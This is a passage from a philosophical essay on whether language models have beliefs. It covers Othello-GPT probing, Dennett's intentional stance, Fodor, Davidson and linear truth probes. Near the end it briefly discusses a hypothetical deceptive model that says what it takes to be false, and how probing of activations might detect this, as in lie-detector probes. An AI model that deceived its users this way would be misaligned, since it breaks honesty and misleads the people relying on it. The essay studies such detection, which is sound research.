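- The state helps to cause the system's behaviour.
- It does so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
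- Relations among the internal states mirror relations among the things they represent.
- Something like natural selection gave the states their function.

They argue that language models meet all five. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists didn't include the rules or describe the board, but probes could still be used to identify from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

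That result alone doesn't show that Othello-GPT represents the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activations might record only the list of moves, and that a powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training and compute the board from that list. Only the probe would then represent the board. To rule this out, researchers changed the activations that the probe relied on. The model's next moves changed to fit the altered board, which would not have happened if only the probe had represented it.

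*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses the same experiments but sets out a single account of representation. According to Yetman, a system represents something, such as the colour of a square, if it meets four conditions. It has an internal state that carries information about the colour. It can exploit this information. Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly with respect to the colour, so that small changes in circumstances don't upset the behaviour. And the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

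Information here has a mathematical definition. The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain the value of X is, and H(X|Y) measures how uncertain it remains once Y is known. The information that Y carries about X is the difference:

> I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

If a square is equally likely to be black or white, its entropy is one bit. If knowing an activation settles the colour, the remaining entropy is zero, so the activation carries one bit of information about the square. It carries none if the colour is just as uncertain as before.

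Representing something takes more than carrying information about it. A street map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about which ink the printer had in stock. Under Yetman's other conditions, the map doesn't represent the ink, because nothing a driver does with the map depends on the information about ink.

Neither of these accounts equates representation with belief. Yetman is explicitly neutral about whether language models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein think that beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, and leave open whether language models have them. Rewording a prompt slightly can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one set of goals. They consider two answers to this problem. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model might have one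 stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. They find better evidence of planning in software agents that write and test code over many steps, although these agents take their goals from the user's instructions and usually begin each session with no memory of the last.

Even if researchers find a state in a model that represents Canberra as the capital of Australia, this doesn't yet support the claim that the model believes it. The model might equally have such a state while supposing this for the sake of argument. According to step (2), the state behind a belief explanation is a representation, but it doesn't follow that every representation is a belief.

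### Turning internal findings into attitudes

Chalmers starts instead with the attitudes that people want to know about. His research programme, propositional interpretability, aims to explain AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. His main challenge to researchers is thought logging, which means building a system that keeps a running list of another system's attitudes. A short log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, the judgement, held with a probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself.

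A complete log may be impossible. If a system believes p, it arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so the list would never end. Chalmers suggests recording only judgements that are currently active, or those that matter most.

The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind, and asked how we could work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Nobody has such knowledge of a person, but researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of the computations in a language model. Goldstein and Levinstein expect this knowledge to make it easier for representationalists than for interpretationists to find out whether models have beliefs.

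Even if we know a model's computations, we need a theory of what gives internal states their content to get from an activation pattern to "it judges that the queen move will win". Chalmers divides most such theories into those based on information, which concern what causes a state, and those based on use, which concern what effects it has. Probing relies mainly on information, and editing mainly on use. He thinks no complete theory is available, but that interpretability research may help produce one.

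Existing methods also fall short in practice. To train a probe for a proposition, a researcher has to know when the proposition is true, which is easy for an Othello board but difficult for most other subjects. She must also choose the proposition in advance. Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly get around this by training separate probes to recognise names and countries, and another to detect which name goes with which country. They can then combine the outputs to get a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy" without training a probe for it. Their method works only for a narrow range of statements.

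Chalmers also describes two extensions of thought logging. Reason logging would show which attitudes led to which others, so it would answer the kind of question Ramsey and colleagues raise about Clouseau. Mechanism logging would add the internal mechanism responsible for each attitude. Since mechanism logging is an addition, a basic log could explain the chess program's move correctly without mentioning any activations. A reader could understand the move without knowing about the activations, though the researchers would need to know about them to write the log. According to (4), however, the internal findings belong in the explanation itself.

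### Claiming that a state exists and identifying it

Even if steps (1) to (3) are all true, (4) doesn't follow from them. According to step (1), someone who explains an output by the belief that p is committed to this claim:

The model was in some state that had the content p and helped to cause the output.

This is an existential claim, because it means that there is a state of a certain kind but doesn't specify which one. A researcher who identifies that state as a particular pattern of activations in the twentieth layer makes a further claim. A fire investigator who reports that someone deliberately set a warehouse on fire has explained the fire and ruled out faulty wiring, even if nobody ever learns who did it. Similarly, "it said 'Canberra' because it believed that Canberra is the capital" can be true and informative even when nobody knows which state the belief is.

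What an explanation has to include depends on what someone wants to know. A defender of (4) might point out that the state is part of the full story whether or not anyone can name it. But so are the voltages in the computer's chips, and an answer that omits them isn't defective for that reason.

In "Program Explanation: A General Perspective" (1990), the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit drew a useful distinction between process and program explanations. A process explanation identifies the particular cause of an event and describes how it produced the event. A program explanation cites a more general property whose presence ensures that some suitable cause or other exists. The name comes from computer programs, which ensure that certain things happen in a machine without being among the electrical events that bring them about.

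Suppose a sealed glass flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. A process explanation identifies the molecules that hit the glass hard enough to break it. The program explanation is that the water was boiling, which made it practically certain that some molecules would do this. We also learn from the program explanation, but not from the process explanation, that if these molecules had missed, others would have cracked the glass instead.

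A belief can explain a model's outputs in a similar way. One belief covers the answers in English and French and the advice to the tourist, whereas a process explanation would have to describe each case separately. Yetman makes a similar point about a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. An explanation based on its neurons would change with each route, but if the squirrel represents its goal and the space around it, one explanation covers every route.

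The comparison with the flask also raises a difficulty for step (1). No single molecule is boiling, so the molecules that crack the glass don't have the property that the program explanation cites. If beliefs work the same way, the model as a whole may believe that Canberra is the capital although none of the states that produce its answer has that content. Program explanation therefore supports the idea that we can explain an output without naming its internal cause, but not the further claim that the cause has the content p. Someone who accepts step (1) needs another reason, such as Fodor's argument that reasoning is computation over symbols.

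### When identifying the state matters

An existential claim is a poor explanation if there is serious doubt whether anything makes it true. For a language model, one alternative to representation is a look-up table, which matches stored inputs with stored outputs. A multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 gives correct answers without calculating anything, but it has no answer for 13 × 12. Yetman accepts that language models sometimes work like this, but argues that Othello-GPT doesn't. When the researchers retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, 99.98% of its moves were still legal in tests that included those games. The best result after ordinary training was 99.99%.

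This result supports the claim that some state of Othello-GPT keeps track of the board, but doesn't identify that state. Yetman doesn't think behaviour alone can prove such a claim. In his example, Maha is driving home when her partner asks her to collect their children from school. She gets there, although she has never driven to the school from where she is. She may have a map, but she may also have tried every road, or followed a rule such as taking every second right turn.

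Maha's case is less troubling than it first seems because it describes only one trip. If she also arrived promptly from other places and when some roads were closed, she was probably not trying every road or counting right turns. Further tests of a model's behaviour can remove many similar doubts. Finding and changing the relevant internal state can remove more, as the edits to Othello-GPT did. Failing to find such a state is less conclusive, because a simple probe may miss information the model can use.

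Identifying the state also matters when two candidates predict different outputs. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues studied BERT, an earlier language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT might have recognised when a sentence follows, or it might have used a shortcut, treating a sentence as following whenever all its words occurred in the first one. Both explanations predict the correct answer for "The judge slept and the lawyer left" and "The lawyer left". Only the shortcut predicts that BERT will treat "The lawyer thanked the judge" as following from "The judge thanked the lawyer". BERT often relied on the shortcut and failed on sentence pairs chosen to expose it.

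Predicting BERT's answers requires knowing which rule it follows, but not where the network stores that rule. McCoy and colleagues found the shortcut by testing BERT on the right sentences, and didn't need to find the part of the network responsible for it. Looking inside the network becomes more important when nobody knows which inputs would distinguish the candidate rules, or when those rules give the same output on every input anyone can try.

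Identifying a state and finding out when it affects the output can also show that a belief explanation is false, even though the model has a state with the right content. Neel Nanda and colleagues found such a case in Othello-GPT. When they changed its representation of a square from one player's colour to the other's, its predicted moves changed accordingly. But late in a game the model often computed its next move before it had computed the board, probably because by then almost every empty square is a legal move. An explanation of one of these late moves by what the model took the board to be would cite a state that exists in the model but played no part in the move. Similarly, Clouseau's belief about the hotel would have played no part in his conclusion if he had reasoned only from the train.

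## The case that attributing beliefs is enough

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) rejected step (1). In his view, someone who explains an output by a belief is describing a pattern in what the system does, and isn't committed to there being an internal state with the same content. He began, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), with the idea of a system whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs to it.

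Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. Someone who takes the physical stance relies on physics, for example to predict that the computer will fall if she drops it. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it works as its makers intended, so that pressing the reset button starts a new game. Someone playing against the computer usually takes the intentional stance. She assumes that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, works out its best move, and expects it to make that move, so if she has left her queen undefended, she expects the computer to take it.

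The same method works for a language model. A user can reason that the model had ample opportunity to learn Australia's capital from its training text, and that its developers trained it to be helpful. She can then predict that it will send a tourist who wants to see the federal parliament to Canberra. According to Dennett, if such predictions succeed reliably over a wide enough range, the system has the beliefs, and no further fact about its internal workings could show otherwise.

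One can also predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to remain there. Dennett answered that this gives nobody a prediction they didn't already have. But someone playing against a chess computer has no practicable way to predict its moves without the intentional stance.

### A belief that nobody wrote into the program

In a review of *The Language of Thought*, reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to chase that queen around the board. The program explicitly represented many things, but none of those representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from the rest of the program's workings. Someone who searched the code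 for this belief would not find it, but would be wrong to conclude that the programmer had misdescribed the program.

Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* that only the steps in a mental process need explicit symbols. If a chess program considers a queen move and rejects it because a knight could take the queen, it has to represent the move and the capture. The preference for early queen moves is a tendency that results from such steps, not one of the steps, so Fodor can accept the programmer's remark without finding a symbol for the preference.

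With this reply, defenders can keep the theory, but they have to accept that people can usefully and correctly attribute some beliefs that nothing in the system represents. We then have to ask whether each belief we attribute to a language model is like the preference about the queen or like the threat from the knight. "It thinks it should apologise when a user complains" is probably like the preference. "It believes that Canberra is the capital" looks more like the threat when the model is working out where to send the tourist, since the advice seems to depend on that fact. But this is a guess about how the model arrives at its advice, and predicting the advice correctly doesn't confirm it.

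### When a pattern is real

Beliefs may be more than convenient fictions even if they aren't internal items. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares them to centres of gravity. Nobody could find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, yet it can be true that the chair tipped over because its centre of gravity was no longer above its legs. Dennett contrasts this with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but has no use in science.

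Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list. His examples are grids of 900 dots that form black and white stripes, with different amounts of noise added. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If noise has changed only nine dots, we can describe the stripes and list the exceptions. Ten bits can locate any dot, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the exceptions take 90 bits and the whole description is far shorter than the list. If every dot had a 50% chance of changing, the stripes would be gone, and almost certainly no description would be much shorter than the list.

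By this test, the belief about Canberra is a real pattern in a model's outputs if attributing it saves us from listing the answers in English and French, the quiz options and the advice to the tourist separately. A few wrong answers would count as noise. The test also makes an earlier worry more precise. If a small model's claims about Canberra follow no pattern, a list of beliefs that accounts for them will be about as long as the list of claims, so attributing those beliefs explains nothing.

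With a complicated enough key, we can read a pattern into anything, so the test may seem too easy to pass. For example, we could pair the successive states of a cooling cup of coffee with the moves of a famous chess game. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion, based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short program can compute the interpretation. The coffee doesn't meet this criterion, because its key would have to contain the whole chess game. A language model's outputs are already in English, so reading beliefs from them needs almost no key, whereas reading the same beliefs from its activations might need a long one.

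### Explanations at different levels

Fodor himself gave one of the best reasons to think that belief explanations need not describe a system's internal details. In "Special Sciences" (1974), he argued that the laws of sciences such as economics and psychology need not reduce to laws of physics. His example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other. Every payment is a physical event, but handing over coins, handing over strings of shells and signing a cheque have nothing in common that would interest a physicist.

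Suppose the economic law says that S₁ leads to S₂. Its translation into physics would be:

> (P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ) leads to (Q₁ or Q₂ or … or Qₘ)

Here the Ps are all the physical forms that S₁ can take, and the Qs are all those that S₂ can take. Fodor denies that this is a law of physics, because only the economic law gives us a reason to group the Ps together. Similarly, people, aliens and language models might all believe that Canberra is the capital even though their states have nothing physical in common.

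Dennett makes a related point with two black boxes in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Box A has two buttons, box B has a red, a green and an amber light, and a wire connects the boxes. The first button always makes the red light flash, and the second always makes the green light flash. Scientists find that each press sends a long string of ones and zeros along the wire, usually one they haven't seen before. They can trace exactly how any string turns on its light, but they can't find anything the strings from the first button have in common.

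The builders then explain that each box contains a large store of facts about the world, written in its own code. The first button makes A send a true sentence, and the second makes it send a false one. B translates the sentence, checks it against its own store, and flashes red for true, green for false and amber if it can't tell. The scientists' circuit description accounts for every flash but doesn't explain why the first button always produces red. The Spanish article *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* recounts a similar answer Dennett gave Robert Nozick, that an extraterrestrial who could compute every local chain of physical causes but never took a higher-level view would miss something real.

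*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) draws on three levels of description that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in *Vision* (1982): what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical means of carrying out that algorithm. People detect temperature, for instance, to avoid being too hot or too cold. They detect it by comparing the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors, and nerve cells in the skin and brain carry out the comparison. These descriptions are compatible, and Shevlin uses this point against critics who say that language models have no beliefs because they only predict tokens or multiply matrices. If that inference were good, a complete account of the brain's algorithms would show that people have no beliefs either.

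Both sides can therefore take a premise from Fodor, who held that beliefs require internal representations and that we can explain things in psychological terms without knowing how they are physically realised. He could consistently hold both because he thought representations belong to psychology. The black boxes fit his view as well as Dennett's, since the builders' explanation refers to the facts stored inside. If B held only a list of strings to match with each light, the lights might flash in the same order, but the builders' explanation would be false. Marr also thought that all three levels would have a place in understanding vision. So the argument from levels shows that we can keep a belief explanation once we know the mechanism, but not that we can always ignore the mechanism.

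### Starting from what models do

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue, without relying on any theory of belief, that language models have beliefs. They start with observations any user can make, such as that ChatGPT understands and correctly answers a question about the capital of France. They add that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something also believes it. They use similar steps to conclude that ChatGPT has intentions and goals.

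They treat behaving in this way as evidence of belief, whereas Dennett says it is what believing consists in. Finding Jones over a corpse with a knife in his hand is likewise evidence that he is the murderer. They also argue that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without, and would put the success rate well above 99%. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that gave canned replies, didn't fool anyone for long.

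That success rate may be weak evidence about how well people judge language models. Until recently, almost everything people met that had a mind was an animal, so someone who only checked whether a thing was an animal would have done about as well. Cappelen and Dever reply that people don't seem to judge this way, since they readily attribute mental states to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But this doesn't show that people would be right about such creatures if they existed. Even someone who can always tell whether a thing has a mind may be bad at telling what it believes, which they would need to do to explain the answer "Canberra".

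Cappelen and Dever also argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for discovering a mental state. Suppose Claude is given "if A then B", "if B then C" and "if C then D", and concludes "if A then D". A sceptic might deny that it reasoned from one step to the next, because researchers who look inside see only linear algebra. Cappelen and Dever reply by imagining a "Chomsky module", a part of the brain that contains the rules of grammar.

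In Cappelen and Dever's example, a speaker puts sentences together by shortcuts, such as swapping words in sentences she remembers, without using this module as she talks. When her brain is less busy, the module checks some of the results and corrects the shortcuts. Researchers who recorded her brain as she spoke would find only the shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever say that she is still following the rules, because the rules have shaped the shortcuts and determine which of her sentences are mistakes. A linguist or a whole community of speakers could correct her instead of the module, and then there would be no rules in her head to find.

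Cappelen and Dever illustrate the other half of the claim with a system that identifies animals in pictures. Researchers find the image that most strongly activates one of its units, judge that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the system recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, which the researchers themselves interpreted as a snout. If a pattern shaped like Argentina lit up in someone's brain whenever she thought of Aristotle, that wouldn't show that she was thinking about Argentina. Cappelen and Dever allow that such findings could support conclusions about thought if researchers combined them with further philosophical argument.

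The snout example is a fair warning against trusting labels, though researchers who change a unit and watch what happens have more evidence than a picture. The Chomsky module is less convincing as a reason to ignore internals. The speaker may follow the rules, but her shortcuts explain why she chose this sentence over another grammatical one, or why she made a particular mistake. A language model's training is a little like the linguist's corrections, so perhaps the model can follow rules of logic that nobody will find inside it. We would still need to know its shortcuts to explain its particular errors.

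### Whether belief depends on architecture

Shevlin asks how much our ordinary psychological concepts imply about mechanisms. By some estimates, about 4% of people have aphantasia, meaning they report little or no mental imagery. They can still do tasks that other people do with imagery, such as judging how an object would look if rotated. We say that they do these tasks without mental imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of it, so our concept of mental imagery seems to include something about how people do such tasks. Shevlin calls concepts like this "deep", and concepts that apply whatever the mechanism "shallow".

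He suggests that belief is fairly shallow. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against factory farms, we say she believes eating meat is wrong, without first learning how her brain produces this behaviour. We might withdraw the claim if we found out she was only trying to impress someone, but we could learn that from further facts about her life, without studying her brain.

Shevlin cites Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), who think it is part of the nature of beliefs that people acquire them automatically and feel bad when evidence contradicts them. Language models are unlikely to have beliefs of that kind. Shevlin replies that we can look for a broader kind that covers both people and models. Biologists who study vertebrate eyes, for example, treat one type of light-sensitive cell as essential, but those who study vision in all animals need a category that also covers insects, whose cells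 respond to light by a different mechanism. He accepts that the search might fail. He also thinks that chess computers would not have beliefs of this broader kind in any interesting way, because their "beliefs" concern only the game.

The features people use to apply a concept can differ from what makes it apply. For thousands of years, people identified gold by its colour and weight without knowing any chemistry, and some of what they called gold was pyrite. A representationalist can say the same about belief: we attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour, but whether we are right depends on what produces the behaviour. Shevlin deliberately sets aside the question of what gives internal states their content, so his argument can't settle this. It supports a claim about evidence, that we can attribute beliefs before anyone looks inside a model, better than it supports Dennett's view of what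 believing is.

Shevlin also co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues 2025), which defends a similar default. If something behaves as though it has beliefs, we may attribute beliefs to it until we find a good reason not to. One possible reason is that its success is fragile. A student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's has probably memorised answers. Grzankowski and colleagues think this reasoning is sound but easy to misuse. For example, models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", but a model may receive that word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. They compare the error to a failure of perception.

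Another possible reason to reject a belief explanation is that the model's training or mechanism already explains its outputs. This is a good reason only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that both conditions are hard to meet. A model trained to predict the next token must complete "2 + 2 =" and "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", so predicting tokens includes doing arithmetic and logic problems. And "it predicts the next token" fits any output, whereas if we say "it can work out what other people believe", we can predict what else the model should be able to do.

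These replies are good, but the strawberry example is awkward for anyone who thinks that attributing beliefs is always enough. To defend the model's ability to count, Grzankowski and colleagues explain its error by the way it receives text. This is a fact about the model's workings, in the sense introduced at the start, even though it isn't a finding about activations. They therefore treat something other than the model's beliefs as needed for explanation.

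### A lookup table and a clever horse

The best-known objection to judging minds by behaviour comes from the philosopher Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), which imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It could pass as a person in any conversation within the limit, but it seems no more intelligent than a jukebox. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

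Nobody could build Block's machine, because its table of replies would be too large. If there were only a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, there would be 10⁸¹ different conversations of 27 turns, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. No language model has room for such a table, so a model that does well in long and varied conversations must do more than look up answers. Cappelen and Dever add that the mere possibility of a fake is no reason to doubt good evidence, just as the mere possibility that Jones is innocent doesn't clear him. A sceptic would have to say what Block's machine lacks and then show that language models lack it too.

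These replies work for someone who treats behaviour as evidence of belief, but Dennett needs a further one. If believing is a matter of how a system behaves, a machine with the right behaviour has beliefs whether or not anyone could build it. He could accept this, or add that the behaviour must not come from a stored list. The truth of a belief attribution would then depend partly on the system's internals, but the condition would only rule out one kind of mechanism, without requiring a separate internal state for each belief.

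Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Asked for seven times two, he tapped his hoof fourteen times. Investigators tested him with and without blinkers, and with questioners who didn't know the answers. He did well only if the questioner knew the answer, because he was responding to the questioner's slight, unintended movements. Philosophers often use the story to show that impressive behaviour can mislead, but the investigators discovered the mistake by observing more behaviour, without examining the horse's brain. Their new explanation was also psychological, since Hans noticed the movements and acted on them.

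### Children, crows and models

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, accepts this point about Hans but thinks that behaviour is not enough for language models. He criticises a 2023 study in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 a wide range of tasks, some based on psychological tests, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence.

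Grzankowski argues that when a child passes such a test, we have good reason to think she passed it in much the same way as an adult would. We know from evolutionary biology and neuroscience that the two have similar brains. We have weaker evidence of the same kind about a crow that bends a straw to fish food out of a bottle. A language model runs on silicon and has learned from much of the internet, so we can't assume that what explains an adult's success also explains the model's.

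One reply is that people attributed beliefs to children and crows, often correctly, long before anyone knew about evolution or neurons. So they didn't need to know the biology to make the attributions, but this doesn't fully answer Grzankowski. The attributions may have been reliable because of the similarities, whether or not anyone knew about them. If so, we can't expect the same reliability where the similarities are missing.

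Grzankowski also gives an example of a process that looks more intelligent from the outside than it is. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, supplies "Mary" as the missing last word of a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then hands some milk to somebody. A person might do so because she understands giving and knows that people rarely give things to themselves. Researchers who traced the model's computation found a simpler procedure, which Grzankowski thinks involves no grasp of giving: the model finds the names, drops any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left.

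A well-chosen sentence could have raised the same suspicion. If John and Mary are waiting, John has nothing to drink, and Peter therefore gives a bottle of milk to one of them, the answer should be "John", but the procedure drops that name. However, this test is much easier to think of once we know the procedure.

In another of Grzankowski's examples, two models that decide on mortgages both reject every Hispanic applicant. One represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it, while the other responds to some bizarre, irrelevant property that exactly those applicants happen to share. The models make the same decision about every actual applicant, but he thinks only the first implements bigotry. Testing them on invented applications could tell them apart if someone guessed which property to vary. Grzankowski doesn't want to replace belief explanations, and he says that explaining a man's waving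 a book by his wish to swat a fly doesn't compete with an account of his brain. But he claims that we should check what is producing a language model's behaviour before we trust a belief explanation of it.

His later work with Shevlin and the others puts the burden of proof on the other side, but the two positions are compatible, because we can attribute the belief at first and still have a reason to withdraw that attribution if we discover a procedure like GPT-2 Small's.

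### When several sets of beliefs fit

Suppose a model answers every yes-or-no question about capital cities correctly. It behaves like an honest agent with true beliefs about capitals, but also like an agent who is wrong about every one of these questions and always tries to mislead. The advice to the tourist doesn't distinguish the two, because the second agent would also send him to Canberra, believing it was the wrong place.

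Decision theory gives this problem an exact form. Let p(s) be the probability that an agent assigns to a state of the world s, and let u(s, x) be the value she places on outcome x in that state. An act f produces the outcome f(s) in state s, and she chooses the act with the highest total:

> Σ p(s) · u(s, f(s))

Only the products of probability and value affect a person's choices. Suppose that Ann thinks rain has a probability of 0.8, and Bea thinks it has a probability of 0.4. If Bea values every outcome in rain twice as much as Ann does, and every outcome in dry weather a third as much, the products are the same for both, since 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2. They will always make the same choices, including any bets on the weather, so their choices can't reveal that their beliefs differ. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to someone in rain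 as in dry weather, but they can't infer that from anyone's choices.

Donald Davidson found the same difficulty in speech. What people say depends on both what they believe and what they mean by their words, and an interpreter of an unknown language starts without knowing either. In one of his examples, a man sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use "yawl" to mean ketch. In "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974), Davidson argued that an interpreter must assume that speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent. This assumption rules out the agent who is wrong about every capital. Several interpretations may still fit, but Davidson thought this no more troubling than being able to give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

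The comparison with temperature is reassuring only if the remaining interpretations are different ways of stating the same thing. But in "Real Patterns", Dennett accepts that two people might attribute different beliefs to someone, each predict her behaviour well, and disagree about some of what she will do next, without any deeper fact about which of them has found her real beliefs.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses this problem to argue against thought logging, Chalmers's proposal to keep a running list of an AI system's attitudes. If several incompatible sets of attitudes meet every requirement on a good interpretation, no single list is the correct one, and what goes into the log depends on the interpreter's earlier choices. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only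 one set.

A representationalist will say that we can choose between the candidate interpretations by examining the model's internals, and sometimes this does seem to work. We could describe Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of Othello moves, as tracking which squares are black and which are white, or as tracking which belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent. Both descriptions fit its moves equally well, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. Grzankowski reports that Nanda and colleagues examined the model's activations and found that it represents squares as "mine" and "yours". He expects more such experiments to narrow the range of interpretations further, as experiments on toads have helped biologists work out whether a toad represents flies, moving shadows or food.

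The agent who is wrong about every capital is harder to rule out this way. If researchers found that a model first computed one answer and then reversed it before replying, they would have some evidence that it was trying to mislead. If they found no reversal, they might have a single state that is active for "Canberra is the capital" and leads the model to say so. That state might mark what an honest model takes to be true, or what a deceptive model takes to be false and wants the user to believe. To tell which, researchers would need more than the activations. They would need a theory of what gives the state its content, or else Davidson's assumption that the model is mostly right.

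## What probes find about beliefs inside language models

If a state inside a model marked "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, that would be evidence about what the model believes. Most researchers who look for such a state use probes. To train a probe, they need sentences that the model presumably judges correctly, so they rely on something like Davidson's assumption that a speaker is mostly right.

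### From an activation to a probability

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by its own weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. If h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant, the total is w·h + b. The logistic function turns this total into a probability:

> P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

A total of zero gives a probability of 0.5. Large positive totals give probabilities close to 1, and large negative totals give probabilities close to 0.

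Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the sentence about Canberra produces the activation h = (2, 1), and that the probe has weights w = (1.5, −1) and constant b = −0.5. Then:

> w·h + b = (1.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) − 0.5 = 1.5

The logistic function of 1.5 is about 0.82, so the probe classifies the sentence as probably true.

An algorithm adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels of the training sentences. Researchers then test the probe on new sentences, because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit a few hundred examples by chance.

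Suppose a researcher steers the model by lowering the first number from 2 to 0. The activation becomes (0, 1), the total becomes −1.5, and the probe's probability falls to 0.18. The probability fell because she changed the probe's input. The probe isn't part of the model, and its reading would have fallen whatever the model did next, so the fall doesn't show that the model's belief about Canberra has changed.

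Whether the output changes depends on what the later layers do with the activation. If they use only the second number, and the model's probability of answering "yes" to a question about Canberra is the logistic function of 2 × h₂, that probability is 0.88 both before and after the change. If they use the first number instead, and the probability is the logistic function of 2 × h₁ − 2, it drops from 0.88 to 0.12. The probe gives the same two readings in both cases, so the researcher has to run the rest of the model to find out which case is real.

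### Why early probes failed on "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier, or probe, to tell true sentences from false ones by a model's activations, and it did very well on their test sentences. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that those sentences contained no negations. They included "Penguins can fly", for example, but not "Penguins cannot fly". In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), they tested this method and another one (the results are summarised in Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. This happened even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

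Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded to such failures with cleaner sets of simple true and false statements. They looked for a truth direction in activation space, along which true sentences lie further out than false ones. Subtracting the average activation for the false sentences from the average for the true ones gives one candidate. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise the result as a clear linear structure in large enough models, which carries over from one set of sentences to another. But the direction sometimes differed between closely related sentences, such as positive and negative statements about cities.

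Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models have two directions related to truth. One separates true sentences from false ones in general. The other is sensitive to polarity, that is, to whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. A toy model shows how this could make a probe fail on negations. Let the first number in an activation be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. Let the second number be the same as the first for affirmative sentences and the opposite for negated ones. A probe built by subtracting averages then gives these scores, where positive means "true" and negative means "false":

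| Sentence | Activation | Score, if built from affirmative sentences only | Score, if built from all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Sydney is the capital | (−1, −1) | −4 | −2 |
| Sydney is not the capital | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Canberra is not the capital | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |

The probe built from affirmative sentences weights both numbers equally. It classifies every affirmative sentence correctly but can't classify the negated ones, because their two numbers cancel out. When the probe is built from all four sentences, averaging removes the second number, and the probe classifies every sentence correctly.

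The second number is positive when the sentence would be true without its "not". A model might well compute this as a step in evaluating the negated sentence, so two directions needn't mean it has two rival notions of truth.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the probe that Bürger and colleagues trained correctly classified 94% of a test set of unambiguous truths and lies, using activations from layer 12 of Meta's Llama-3-8B. The 2026 work infers that the model determines whether a statement is true in its early to middle layers. The figure doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since the model might never use the information that the probe picks up.

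*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalling facts, such as the capital of Australia, and become unreliable when judging a statement requires computing and storing intermediate results. Checking that 17, 26 and 38 add up to 81, for example, usually requires first adding 17 and 26 to get 43. Probes also generalise poorly when trained on activations from early layers, which seem to reflect surface features of the sentences.

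### Four conditions for a belief

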